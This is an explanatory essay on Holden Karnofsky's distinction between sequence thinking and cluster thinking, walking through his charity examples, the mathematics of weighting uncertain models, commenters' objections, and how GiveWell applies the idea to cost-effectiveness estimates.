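# Holden Karnofsky's "Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking" and its use against multi-step arguments for AI catastrophe

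## The two styles of thinking and what separates them

Sequence thinking and cluster thinking are two ways of reaching a decision. A sequence thinker builds one chain of reasoning, makes a best guess at each link and acts on the result. A cluster thinker considers the choice from several separate angles, sees which option looks best from each, and weighs the results, limiting how much the less certain ones can count. Holden Karnofsky introduced both terms in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, a June 2014 essay on the GiveWell blog. He was writing about charity, but the distinction also applies to forecasts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence, because some of those forecasts depend on many steps all being true.

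Karnofsky had founded GiveWell in 2007 with Elie Hassenfeld. GiveWell researches charities and tells donors where a dollar does the most good. By 2014 it also ran GiveWell Labs, a joint project with the foundation Good Ventures that looked into more speculative giving and was renamed the Open Philanthropy Project that August. Anyone trying to do the most good per dollar has to compare very different causes. Karnofsky's example was comparing bednets, which protect people in sub-Saharan Africa from malaria, with research on risky responses to climate change or campaigns to stop the abuse of animals on factory farms.

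GiveWell rated options on several criteria and preferred those that did well on more than one, rather than converting everything into a single unit and picking the largest number. Some readers found this strange, because if the aim is to maximize, a high enough score on one important criterion should make up for any weakness elsewhere. Karnofsky wrote the essay to explain why he still limited how much any one criterion could count.

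### Expected value, outside views and chains of conditions

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a one in ten chance of winning $50 has an expected value of $5. The same arithmetic can be used to compare long shots with safe bets. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives has an expected value of 1,000 lives, the same as a project certain to save 1,000 people.

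The numbers that go into such a sum can come from reasoning through the causal steps of the case (an inside view) or from track records, similar cases or expert opinion (an outside view). In *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Luke Muehlhauser (2013) gives the example of a work project that should take six weeks if you add up the time for each step, but three months if you go by how long similar projects took. Muehlhauser thinks outside views work best when the similar cases share a causal structure with the one at hand, and inside views when people understand the causes well and have few good comparisons. He also recommends saying "an outside view" rather than "the outside view", because different comparison cases often give different answers.

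A conjunctive argument needs every one of several conditions to hold, so adding a condition can only lower the probability of its conclusion. For example, a picnic that requires dry weather, a free afternoon and a working car has about a 51% chance of happening if each condition has an independent 80% chance. A disjunctive argument needs only one of several routes to its conclusion to work, so adding a route can only raise the probability. If each of three doors has an independent 20% chance of being unlocked, a visitor has about a 49% chance of getting in.

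### How Karnofsky defines the two styles

Karnofsky defines sequence thinking as making a decision based on a single model of the world. A sequence thinker breaks the decision into key questions, takes a best guess on each, and accepts the conclusion the guesses imply. The argument has the form "A, and B, and C … and N; therefore X". His example is the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in the hope of later revival. Hanson listed ten propositions and gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. If each probability assumes the earlier propositions are true, the chance that all ten hold is about 11% at 80% each and about one in a thousand at 50% each. Whether that chance justifies signing up depends on how valuable revival would be.

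Cluster thinking means looking at a decision from several perspectives, seeing which choice each one implies, and weighing those conclusions against one another. A perspective can be crude, such as the observation that a plan resembles earlier ones that ended badly, or it can be an elaborate model. The cluster thinker doesn't try to combine the perspectives into a single model. Karnofsky considers this the more common way to think.

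The distinction between sequence and cluster thinking is different from the one between conjunctive and disjunctive arguments. In sequence thinking, the output of a single model settles the matter. That model can be conjunctive, as in Hanson's case, but it can also contain alternative routes to an outcome and add up their chances. A disjunctive argument succeeds if any one of its routes holds, whereas a cluster thinker may find one perspective persuasive and still decide the other way because the rest outweigh it.

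The difference between the two styles depends largely on what Karnofsky calls robustness. A view is robust if it would probably stay the same after its holder gained more information, perspectives or intelligence, and a model is robust if an improved version would probably give much the same answer. He admits that this definition is loose, but it separates robustness from precision, since a calculation can run to three decimal places and still leave out the most important factor. For example, a sequence thinker would by default give a 50% chance that a coin lands heads the same weight in a calculation as a 50% chance that a charity fails for some reason nobody has foreseen. A cluster thinker would treat the two figures very differently, because only the coin's comes from a model that is unlikely to be missing anything.

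The cluster thinker acts on that difference by sandboxing, which means capping the influence of an uncertain perspective however high the stakes would be if it were right. In Karnofsky's illustration, a low-certainty argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a low-certainty argument that it is 10 times as promising. Karnofsky clarified in the comments below the essay that importance still affects a perspective's weight, up to a limit set by its certainty. Extremely uncertain arguments can matter only a little, moderately certain ones can matter a lot if the stakes are high, and highly certain ones can outweigh everything else.

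Cluster thinkers often apply "regression to normality," which means requiring more robust support for an argument the stranger its practical implications are. They can do this by counting "conventional wisdom is correct" as one of the perspectives they weigh. Karnofsky sees cluster thinking and regression to normality as only loosely linked. He thinks few sequence thinkers penalize strangeness, but they could, and cluster thinkers could choose not to.

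Karnofsky did not claim these ideas were original. He credited several predecessors, including the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose study of political forecasting covered 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts, according to the Long Now Foundation (2007). Tetlock sorted experts into hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many. According to Cato Unbound, the foxes showed modest but real predictive insight. Karnofsky also named Muehlhauser's proposal to combine many outside views, Jonah Sinick's contrast between many weak arguments and one relatively strong one, Paul Christiano's *Beware brittle arguments* (2013), and Nick Beckstead's *Common sense as a prior* (2013), which advises starting from what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe. Beckstead in turn traced many of his own ideas to Karnofsky.

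### Vaccines or space colonization

Karnofsky illustrates the two styles with a hypothetical choice between two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Charity B does basic research to improve the odds that humanity eventually colonizes space.

The sequence thinker starts by estimating lives saved per dollar. For the vaccines, that is the reduction in a child's risk of death divided by the cost of vaccinating the child. For the research, it is the increase in the probability of colonization, multiplied by the value of colonization in equivalent lives saved, divided by the charity's yearly cost. The sequence thinker then adjusts for everything that might be wrong with these figures. The cluster thinker handles the same considerations differently.

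| Consideration | Sequence thinking | Cluster thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation for the vaccines | Cut by 50%, as costs may be higher and evidence weaker than they look | Strikingly good and unlikely to be badly wrong: a major point for A |
| Calculation for the space research | Cut by 95% as speculative | Good but far less certain: little weight |
| Competence of the organization | A cut by 50%, B cut by 75% | A point for A |
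| Expert opinion | B cut by 80% | A point for A |
| Track record of similar charities | B cut by 95% | A point for A |
| Comparison after all the cuts | B comes out ahead, so choose B | A point for B, to weigh with the rest |

The cuts reduce Charity A's estimate to 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of the original, and Charity B's to 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. Charity B therefore ranks higher whenever its original estimate is more than 2,000 times Charity A's.

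This test is less demanding than it sounds. Karnofsky uses only letters, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the vaccines save one life per $4,000 before any discount. Suppose the research costs $1 million a year and raises the chance of colonization by one in a billion, and that colonization is worth 10¹⁵ lives. The raw estimate for the research is then one life per dollar, 4,000 times better than the vaccines. After the discounts, the vaccines save a life for $16,000 and the research saves one for $8,000, so the sequence thinker funds the research. But it is hard to imagine what evidence could distinguish a chance of one in a billion from one in ten billion, and with the lower guess the research costs $80,000 per life, so the sequence thinker funds the vaccines instead.

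Harsher discounts do not really fix this, because a discount removes a fixed share of an estimate that has no upper limit. Increasing the discount for track record from 95% to 99.5% raises the bar from 2,000 to 20,000, but a thousandfold larger guess about the value of colonization easily clears it.

Cluster thinking limits how much weight the uncertain calculation can carry. Karnofsky assigns no points, but a toy scoring shows the effect. Suppose the comparison in B's favour can count for at most one point because it is so uncertain, while the vaccine calculation, competence, expert opinion and track record count for two points each. The vaccines then win by eight to one, and the score stays the same even if the value of colonization is multiplied by a thousand.

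Karnofsky accepts that a sufficiently robust expected-value calculation should determine the decision in either style, so the two would agree if the calculation for the space research were solid enough. Outside views are uncertain too, since experts have been wrong before and long historical trends sometimes end. A supporter of Charity B therefore needs a better-supported estimate rather than a larger one.

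### Three misreadings

The two styles differ in how they weigh evidence. In the example, both thinkers calculate expected values and consider expert opinion and track records. Both also rely on intuition, since somebody has to guess what colonizing space is worth, so the contrast is not between calculation and intuition. Pure cases are rare. Karnofsky offered the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that compares policies by their costs and benefits, as about the nearest thing to sequence thinking in practice. Ben Todd objected in the comments that a panel of economists makes the final ranking and often departs from the order of the cost-benefit ratios, which looked to him like cluster thinking. Karnofsky replied that the ratios dominate the published reasoning and that the panel does not seem to disclose why it changes the order. Both descriptions seem fair, which suggests that the labels fit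 stages of a decision better than whole organizations.

A cluster thinker may think an event quite likely but, having little confidence in the reasoning behind that estimate, give it little weight in the decision without lowering the estimate itself. A sequence thinker, by contrast, typically deals with uncertainty by changing a parameter, for instance by raising the chance of a serious error from 0.00001% to 1%, and then uses the new figure as if it were well established. Karnofsky also limits the weight of an uncertain perspective whatever its conclusion, so a shaky argument that space research is worthless should count for as little as an equally shaky argument that it is worth trillions of lives. This limit does not favour the sceptic, though regression to normality may separately favour the familiar option.

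Finally, Karnofsky claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions between given options, which he explicitly distinguishes from more accurate beliefs. His cluster thinker chooses the vaccines without settling how likely space colonization is or how much it would be worth, and many different answers to those questions fit that choice. A donor can therefore act on the choice without learning from it whether humanity will colonize space.

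## Why Karnofsky trusts cluster thinking for decisions, and the objections

In the GiveWell essay, Karnofsky argues for cluster thinking the way a cluster thinker would, with several separate but overlapping arguments. He had earlier defended a similar view with a single semi-formal framework, which some readers found convincing, some thought flawed, and many ignored because it was so abstract.

### One bad number in a long chain

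A conclusion can depend heavily on a single guess, as in Hanson's case for cryonics. In *Break Cryonics Down* (2009), Hanson estimated the chance that a person frozen soon could be revived by 2090 as a computer emulation of their brain. His ten steps included civilization surviving, the cryonics organization keeping the body frozen, and the freezing preserving enough detail. He gave nine of them an 80% chance and gave 50% to scientists having workable models of brain cells. The product, 0.8⁹ × 0.5, is between 6% and 7%. For someone earning $50,000 a year, he valued a 5% chance of revival at $125,000, which was about the most that cryonics cost.

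Karnofsky points out that the calculation no longer holds if even one of the ten probabilities should have been 10⁻⁵. If that step is the one about brain cells, the total falls to about 1.3 in a million, and at Hanson's rate the chance is worth about $3.40. Overlooking an unlikely condition would have the same effect. Karnofsky expects such corrections to push people back toward conventional behaviour more often than away from it.

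Hanson's later polls show how widely the guesses can vary. In a July 2024 newsletter, which John Clark (2024) forwarded to a mailing list, Hanson reported his followers' answers on eight similar steps. The median answers multiply to about 0.1%, roughly a sixtieth of his own figure. The lists aren't identical, since the poll also asked whether people would die in a way that allowed freezing, which Hanson had assumed in 2009. But a factor of 30 comes from one difference, because respondents gave cryonics organizations only a 2.7% chance of lasting long enough, while Hanson gave the nearest step on his list 80%.

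A chain can also give too low a probability, because it may leave out other routes to the conclusion. Hanson noted that his product covers revival at a single date, and that the total chance is more like a sum over many dates. A very small estimate also has more room to be too low than too high. A figure of 0.1%, for example, can be at most 0.1 percentage points too high, but almost 100 points too low. Karnofsky's argument is therefore strongest against a chain that ends in a high number and recommends something unusual. It is much less useful to someone who uses a long chain to dismiss a possibility.

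The researcher Carl Shulman explained extreme results differently. He suggested in the comments on the GiveWell essay that people often get them by exploring the largest possible gains for one cause but not for another. They might, for example, count effects on future generations for only one cause, or assume that only one can work through politics. If they made the best case for each, he argued, the top causes would not end up ten orders of magnitude apart. Karnofsky agreed that this would narrow the gaps but doubted that it would narrow them enough, because somebody still has to guess at things like the long-run effects of bednets. He added that cluster thinking had made him sceptical of huge differences before he considered those effects.

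### Combining forecasts

Karnofsky also appeals to the record of successful forecasters. Prediction systems in finance, software and politics generally combine several models and keep any one from dominating. If one model's answer differed from the rest by a factor of 10¹⁰, the likely cause would be a coding error. He quotes the election forecaster Nate Silver, who gets worried when his forecasts differ radically from his competitors'.

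Research on forecasting supports combining models more clearly than it supports Karnofsky's way of weighting them. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of work, reports that simple averages often beat sophisticated weighting schemes that should in theory do better. If statisticians with long series of data have trouble finding good weights, a donor who judges robustness by feel probably will too. Simple averaging also doesn't limit the influence of outliers, since the average of 10, 12 and 10¹⁰ is more than three billion, so evidence that averaging works is not yet evidence for sandboxing. Karnofsky noted, however, that forecasters often discard outliers, which has a similar effect to sandboxing.

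Donors also lack the feedback that forecasters have, so they can't check which weights have worked. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out in the comments that people often have data for parts of a causal model but none for the final outcome, because nobody has been able to measure it.

Combining forecasts doesn't always make them more cautious. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers, won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) describes how the team aggregated its volunteers' predictions and then "extremized" them by moving them further from 50%. This makes sense when forecasters have different pieces of evidence that point the same way, because together they know more than any one of them.

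In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo criticized a method that looks a lot like cluster thinking, though he was writing about AI forecasting, not Karnofsky's essay. He objected to people mixing inside and outside views using weights they pick by intuition, which he says is neither what Tetlock advises nor what the forecasting tournaments showed. He also thinks looser habits, such as distrusting anything that sounds weird, have gained credibility by association with the careful use of statistics on similar cases. That is a fair challenge to regression to normality. Kokotajlo still thinks each of these habits has its uses. One reviewer of his post disagreed with him, reporting that thinking in terms of a broad "outside view" often improved their own predictions.

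### Impaired judgment

Karnofsky thinks a drunk person who has just worked out a clever argument for jumping from a height should distrust the whole argument rather than adjust its numbers. The same impaired mind would be making the adjustments, so a fixed limit on uncertain arguments gives better protection. He accepts that the comparison with a drunk person is weaker for people who are more rational relative to others, but warns that people easily overestimate their relative rationality.

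He also argues that an amateur stock trader should generally assume a seemingly brilliant tip is worthless, however large the promised gain, because better-informed people have already looked for good opportunities. The same caution applies to anyone who departs from the status quo on a subject they know little about, but less so as they learn more.

However, deciding which perspectives are robust takes judgment, and that judgment can be impaired too. Helen Toner, another commenter, observed that cluster thinking can look very similar to rationalization, in which a person who loses one argument produces another. Beckstead worried about doing this himself. Someone with ten arguments for a view can dismiss the loss of one by pointing to the other nine, so he thought a good cluster thinker should re-examine the rest whenever one is badly weakened. Karnofsky agreed about the danger and admitted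 that he often mistakes rationalization for sound judgment and vice versa. He said he gives such views an intermediate weight until he knows more. Sequence thinking has an advantage here, because critics can see each step and attack it.

### Ends, means and surprises

Karnofsky thinks some historical fanaticism resembles sequence thinking gone wrong, in that people used one overriding goal, such as a Marxist revolution, to justify terrible acts. He doesn't rule out harmful means, but he thinks the worse the means are, the more robust the case for the ends should be, and a large claimed benefit isn't enough.

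Karnofsky himself concedes the best reply to this argument. A fanatic can be wrong about how robust an ideology is, and regression to normality can make people conform to terrible beliefs. In a society that accepted slavery, for example, abolition seemed strange. Requiring robust support protects people from radical harm, but it can also make it harder to end harms that a society already accepts.

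Karnofsky expects most of a donation's good to come through effects the donor never thought of. An explicit model can't list those effects, but he believes outside views often indicate whether they will be good or bad. Expert opinion, for instance, may reflect arguments the donor hasn't heard, and actions that follow common-sense morality often seem to have unplanned good effects.

In *Cluelessness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) takes a much more pessimistic view of unknown effects. He argues that people who care impartially about all the consequences of their actions know too little about those consequences to say which action is better. In *Why existing approaches to cause prioritization are not robust to unawareness*, he argues that relying on the model that seems to leave out the least may not help, because even that model may leave out too much to rank the options. Rules that worked on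 a human scale may also fail when the consequences include the far future. The objection is weaker for a donor who mainly wants to help people alive today, and DiGiovanni allows that someone could accept it and still prefer cluster thinking to sequence thinking.

### What sequence thinking does better

Karnofsky nevertheless believes that the world needs more sequence thinking, even more than it needs more cluster thinking. He thinks most people pay far too much attention to what seems normal, and a chain of reasoning can lead them to conclusions that convention would have ruled out. Sequence thinking also helps people notice differences in scale. He himself at first resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important, including the potential gains from letting workers move between countries and some researchers' views about the worst global catastrophic risks. They looked to him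 like naive chains of logic, and he underestimated how much work had gone into them.

Breaking an estimate into parts also makes it more transparent. Hanson imagines two people arguing about whether it is faster to drive or fly to Times Square. One estimates the time for each part of both journeys, while the other insists on a total and won't discuss the parts, which leaves them little to examine together. Hanson thought the economist Tyler Cowen had done much the same when he dismissed cryonics as extremely unlikely overall. Cowen replied that Hanson's own evaluation was just as holistic. Karnofsky partly agrees with each. He thinks a breakdown makes the guesses visible, but that people may judge a whole decision better than its parts.

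In Karnofsky's experience, people who rely on sequence thinking also ask naive questions at first but eventually understand a subject better than cluster thinkers do. Cluster thinkers often hold reasonable views about subjects they barely know, but their views improve less with study.

As a rule, Karnofsky uses sequence thinking to explore ideas and cluster thinking to make decisions. He makes an exception for promising new ideas, which he will sometimes act on even when he expects them to be wrong in their current form. Doing so should help people test and improve the idea, and it shouldn't interfere with a better option. Someone might therefore promote the philosopher Peter Singer's case for giving more to charity without giving as much as Singer argues they should.

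The rule is in some tension with another of Karnofsky's arguments, the one he expected to persuade the fewest readers. He thinks sequence thinkers tend to settle on a best guess too soon and then act on it instead of looking for reasons to change it. Their models often depend on a few numbers that are very hard to learn more about, such as the value of space colonization. Sequence thinking may therefore work well for exploration only with a sceptical audience. Karnofsky makes a similar point, that having to persuade cluster thinkers pushes people to investigate their speculative ideas more thoroughly.

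### The mathematics of uncertain models

Karnofsky also tried to express the idea mathematically. Suppose you will win $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and another $100 if a business you barely understand goes public, which you give a 50% chance. Each opportunity has an expected value of $50. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, explains how the coin calculation could still deserve more weight.

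He treats every way of looking at a decision as a model that gives an estimate, eᵢ, of the action's expected value. Because the model is imperfect, an improved version might give a different answer. A probability distribution describes the possible answers. Its mean is eᵢ, and its standard deviation, uᵢ, measures how uncertain the model is. If the distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and uncorrelated, the combined estimate is:

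Σ(eᵢ/uᵢ²) / Σ(1/uᵢ²)

Each estimate has a weight of 1/uᵢ², so a model with ten times the uncertainty gets a hundredth of the weight. Imagine that your past investments suggest you will lose $20, with an uncertainty of $10. If the uncertainty of the coin calculation is $1, the combined estimate is a gain of about $49. If the uncertainty of the business calculation is $100, the combined estimate is a loss of about $19. You should take the coin bet and turn down the business, although both calculations gave $50. (These uncertainties are invented.)

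Without the condition about correlation, two versions of the same idea would count twice. Karnofsky added the condition to the page in October 2014, after a commenter, Colin Rust, pointed out that the formula depends on it. Rust also gave a more general formula that accounts for correlations between models.

The formula does not limit how far an extreme claim can move the result. Suppose an ordinary model gives 1,000 with an uncertainty of 100, and a speculative one gives a million with an uncertainty of a million. The combined estimate stays almost exactly at 1,000. But if the speculative estimate rises to 10⁵⁰ and its uncertainty stays at a million, the combined estimate jumps to about 10⁴². Sandboxing works here only if the user assigns more uncertainty to larger claims.

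Karnofsky describes people who hear that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives and don't feel confident enough to put the chance below one in a million. They conclude that the donation saves 10⁴⁴ lives in expectation, and so go from confusion to certainty about something astonishing. In a related puzzle, Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands money and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. Karnofsky would happily pay $1 for a well-established 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, but he would refuse the stranger. He gives the estimate of the stranger's honesty almost no weight because it is so uncertain, rather than lowering the probability until the expected value favors refusing.

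Beckstead found a case where the formula seems to go wrong. One model gives 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10, and another gives 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The combined estimate is (10 + 1)/(0.01 + 0.0001), or about 1,089. Beckstead thought it should be much closer to 10,000, since the second model makes a value near 1,000 almost impossible. Karnofsky defended the result, arguing that the first model makes a high value even less likely.

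But 1,089 is about 9 standard deviations from the first estimate and 89 from the second, so it is very implausible under either model. Cotton-Barratt more sensibly concluded that one of the models must be badly wrong. Beckstead instead proposed giving each model a probability of being correct and averaging the estimates by those weights, which yields 5,500 if the models are equally likely. Karnofsky replied that this suits rival theories of which only one can be true, whereas he had in mind overlapping ways of looking at the same question. The distinction is reasonable, but his formula still works poorly when models give precise but incompatible estimates.

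### Alice's $1,000

Karnofsky illustrated the framework with an invented investor in *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"* (2014). Alice's friend Bob wants to build a new operating system for smartphones, and she is considering a $1,000 investment for 1% of his company. She has three ways of estimating what her share will be worth in five years:

- If Bob succeeds, the company could be worth $20 billion. Alice guesses that the chance is 1 in 10,000, which makes her share worth $20,000, but she could imagine anything from $20 to $20 million.
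- Investors like Alice earn about 1.3 times their money over 3.5 years, which comes to $1,454 over five.
- Two friends who have heard Bob's pitch are pessimistic, and Alice takes their views to imply about $500.

Jacob Steinhardt, who helped Karnofsky with the example, gave all three estimates fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are relatively likely. He combined them by taking the geometric mean of their probability densities, which gave a median of $960. Karnofsky then changed only the optimistic model. Raising its estimate to $10⁵⁰ and making it far more uncertain lowered the median to $896. Making the model more robust, with an 80% chance that an improved version would give at least $10,000, raised the median to $6,569.

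Cotton-Barratt objected that Karnofsky had presented medians as if they were expected values. A few enormous outcomes can pull the expected value, or mean, far above the median. Karnofsky added a note to the supplement in July 2014 and posted the means in the comments.

| Optimistic model | Combined median | Combined mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $960 | $5,289 |
| $10⁵⁰, far more uncertain | $896 | $5,310 |
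| More robust | $6,569 | $11,674 |

Cotton-Barratt replied that the wildly optimistic model had more than doubled the mean, but he appears to have matched the figures to the wrong cases. The worked example describes the wildly optimistic $10⁵⁰ case before the more robust one, while Karnofsky's comment listed them in the opposite order. Matching the cases by their medians shows that the wildly optimistic model raised the mean by only 0.4%, while the more robust model more than doubled it. Karnofsky's main point therefore holds for means as well as medians.

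Alice's decision still depends on whether she uses the median, which implies keeping her $1,000 in the first two cases, or the mean, which implies investing in all three. Karnofsky acknowledged that the fat tails made the means unrealistically high, so the example shows how robustness affects an estimate but doesn't show that Alice should turn Bob down.

Cotton-Barratt's objection to the geometric mean is harder to answer. A model that gives every value about the same probability contains almost no information, so combining it with a better model should change very little. Multiplying the two densities leaves the better one unchanged, but taking their geometric mean flattens it. If the better model's density falls to a quarter each time the value doubles, the flattened density falls only to a half, and its tail becomes so fat that the total probability is infinite. An uninformative model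 could then raise the mean without limit. Steinhardt conceded the point. He and Karnofsky had originally multiplied the densities, and they forgot to revise the text when they switched methods.

### When the stakes are highest

Robert Wiblin, a commenter from the effective altruism movement, thought cluster thinking could fail to account for scale. He imagined a charity that promotes space colonization at a time when people believe the solar system is the whole universe. The charity scores 5 out of 5 for potential impact but still loses to a more ordinary charity. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger, but the score is already at its maximum, so the decision stays the same.

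Karnofsky replied that this might be the right reaction. A larger universe makes colonization more valuable, but it doesn't reduce doubts about whether the charity can bring colonization about. Ignoring the discovery would be much harder to defend if there were solid evidence that the charity's work succeeds.

Wiblin also suspected that cluster thinking improves the typical result but lowers the average. It may fail less often, but it fails when one consideration really is far more important than the rest. Suppose 99 decisions are worth one point each and another is worth 1,000. Getting only the big one right scores 1,000 points, compared with 99 for getting all the others right. Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that sequence thinking leads to plainly irrational choices as well as frequent small mistakes. Which approach does better depends on how many false alarms there are. If most of the 99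 ordinary decisions also come with an argument that they are worth 1,000 points, someone who believes every such argument may run out of money before reaching the decision that really is.

Beckstead raised the same problem with a more everyday example. An action would be weird, rude and against company policy, but somebody can imagine a way in which the wrong choice leads to a nuclear meltdown. Beckstead wanted a method that would let the possible meltdown outweigh the other considerations. Under Karnofsky's cap, it could do so if the route to a meltdown is moderately plausible, but not if that route is extremely uncertain.

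A better answer is in the supplement, where Karnofsky writes that he believes in taking precautions against the most threatening risks one can think of, even without precise estimates of expected value. A cluster thinker can treat this principle as a separate perspective. It may be much more robust than any particular story about how the meltdown would happen, so it can support caution even when every such story is shaky.

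## How GiveWell and Open Philanthropy applied the idea

GiveWell chose charities in roughly this way for years before Karnofsky named the method. He set out much of the reasoning in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), where he argued against multiplying a series of rough guesses and funding whichever charity gets the highest number. Some people who favored that approach had told him that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best to support, because any imaginable chance of success would be worth so much.

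### The 2011 posts

Karnofsky compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The older restaurant is the safer choice, but a simple ranking by average score puts the new one first. The beer-ranking site BeerAdvocate avoided this problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three real five-star reviews scored (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13, or about 3.97, while a beer with a hundred of them scored about 4.88.

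He wanted donors to adjust estimates of a charity's impact in a similar way, starting from a prior, which is what they would expect before seeing the estimate. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Suppose experience suggests that the value of an action averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that a particular action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X too. If both distributions are normal, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), which peaks at 0.5 when X is 1 and then falls. An estimate of 10 is adjusted to about 0.1, and an estimate of a million to about a millionth. If a donor instead assumed that the estimate of a million had a 99.99% chance of being wrong and the action being worth nothing, they would still value the action at 100.

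The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in the comments that donors should adjust their estimates, but he thought normal distributions were wrong for extreme cases. He also thought Karnofsky was criticizing badly calculated expected values, not the goal of maximizing expected value. Amodei replied that this understated the practical problem. He said that calculating expected values explicitly can be like explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth, which is valid in principle but hopeless in practice.

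In the November 2011 GiveWell post *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky used the same model to explain why GiveWell looked at charities from many angles. If K independent estimates all equal X, and each is as rough as before, the adjusted value becomes KX/(X² + K). For estimates of 10, the adjusted value is about 0.1 with one estimate, 0.4 with four, and 1.4 with sixteen. When information is poor, a donor can therefore gain more by finding another independent reason to believe in a charity than by finding a charity that claims to do more good. Karnofsky warned that formal cost-effectiveness estimates are rarely independent because they tend to share data and simplifications.

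Shulman objected that a normal prior would make it impossible to believe in the greatest successes of the past, such as smallpox vaccination. He thought a log-normal prior, which allows for larger extremes, was still too narrow. If humanity has a vast future, tracking dangerous asteroids has been enormously valuable. Someone whose prior rules out enormously valuable charities would have to conclude, without any evidence about the future, that humanity almost certainly won't have a vast future. Karnofsky accepted that nobody should literally use a normal prior for lives saved, but he defended the log-normal version and thought his broad conclusion held for other distributions.

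The 2014 essay made the argument depend less on choosing the right prior, because a donor could limit the weight of an uncertain calculation without first deciding how likely every possible result was. In it, Karnofsky also gave chains of reasoning more credit than he had in 2011.

### Cash or deworming

GiveWell (2013) chose that year's top charities based on evidence, directness, transparency and potential to grow, as well as cost-effectiveness. It picked GiveDirectly, which gives money to very poor households, and two charities that treat children for parasitic worms, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI) and the Deworm the World Initiative. GiveWell's best guess was that SCI did two to three times as much good per dollar as cash transfers, but GiveDirectly was the most popular choice for GiveWell staff's own donations.

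GiveDirectly had the only randomized trial of a charity's own work, and it was easy to see how a donation would reach poor people. GiveWell had meanwhile found major limitations in the studies it had been using as evidence of SCI's impact. When Hassenfeld tried optimistic and pessimistic inputs that he considered reasonable, his cost-effectiveness estimates varied by a factor of 20 for SCI and about 300 for Deworm the World. He therefore ignored the cost-effectiveness of deworming when deciding where to give. GiveWell published no numerical ranking but set a minimum amount that it hoped each charity would raise.

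Sinick, who had worked at GiveWell, was surprised that two of the three charities matched the 2010 recommendations of Giving What We Can, a group that relied much more on published cost-effectiveness figures. Another commenter, Peter Hurford, wondered whether GiveWell was researching charities in too much depth. That's a reasonable question, but the extra research did affect how much money GiveWell wanted each charity to get. GiveWell set a lower target for SCI partly because it knew less about how SCI operated.

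### The argument over uncertainty

Several entrants in GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest criticized GiveWell for relying on single best guesses. GiveWell answered them in detail in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023).

Noah Haber, one of the winners, was worried about the "optimizer's curse". If twenty programs are equally good but researchers measure them with noisy studies, the program that looks best will usually be one whose estimate was too high by chance, so a funder who always picks the top result will usually be disappointed. Haber wanted GiveWell to give every important input a range of possible values and then run Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each input and recalculates the result. GiveWell would then judge each program by a low point in its range of results, such as the 20th percentile.

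GiveWell agreed to publish the 25th and 75th percentiles for key inputs and to run simple simulations for some programs, including its top charities. In an example for bednets in Uganda, its best guess was that the nets were 18 times as cost-effective as cash, with 25th and 75th percentiles of 7 and 27.

But GiveWell refused to rank programs by low-percentile estimates, because it had already discounted weak evidence. One study found that deworming children raised their adult income by 10%, and GiveWell counted only 13% of that effect, or an increase of 1.3%. Penalizing the program again for the same uncertainty would push the estimate below what GiveWell believed. GiveWell admitted that it couldn't prove its discounts were right, since it never observes the true effect. It also found places where it had trusted noisy data too much. For example, its model reduced the benefits of mosquito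 nets by 59% in Chad because of insecticide resistance, but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria.

Neither approach helps if the model leaves out something important, because a simulation varies only the inputs somebody thought to include. GiveWell therefore also asks whether experts it trusts like a program, whether the explanation of how it works is convincing, and whether the charity has a good track record. It doesn't always convert the answers into the same units as its estimates. It defended this practice by linking to Karnofsky's 2014 essay and writing that the arguments "still ring true". It had also spoken to decision-makers at four organizations in finance and philanthropy, none of whom would rely entirely on a quantitative model. Those interviews show that GiveWell's practice is not unusual, but not that it leads to better decisions.

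GiveWell's method mixes the two styles. It discounts the effect of deworming by 87% and then uses the new figure as normal, as Karnofsky's sequence thinker would. GiveWell also finds it easier to judge a single input than a final cost-effectiveness figure, whereas Karnofsky suspected that people may judge a whole decision better than its parts. The difference matters less for bednets than for space colonization, because no plausible correction to the number of malaria deaths would multiply the result by a trillion. GiveWell conceded that it had no consistent way to decide how much weight to give the outside perspectives.

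Some critics wanted to quantify much more. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness modeller at a large pharmaceutical company, argued in 2022 under the forum name Froolow that uncertainty analysis can show which unknowns matter. GiveWell had accidentally left indirect malaria deaths out of its estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation. Bates calculated that including them would make the foundation the most cost-effective charity only if preventing one malaria death also prevented at least 1.44 indirect deaths. GiveWell estimated from the research that the figure was between 0.5 and 1, so the mistake hadn't changed which charity ranked first.

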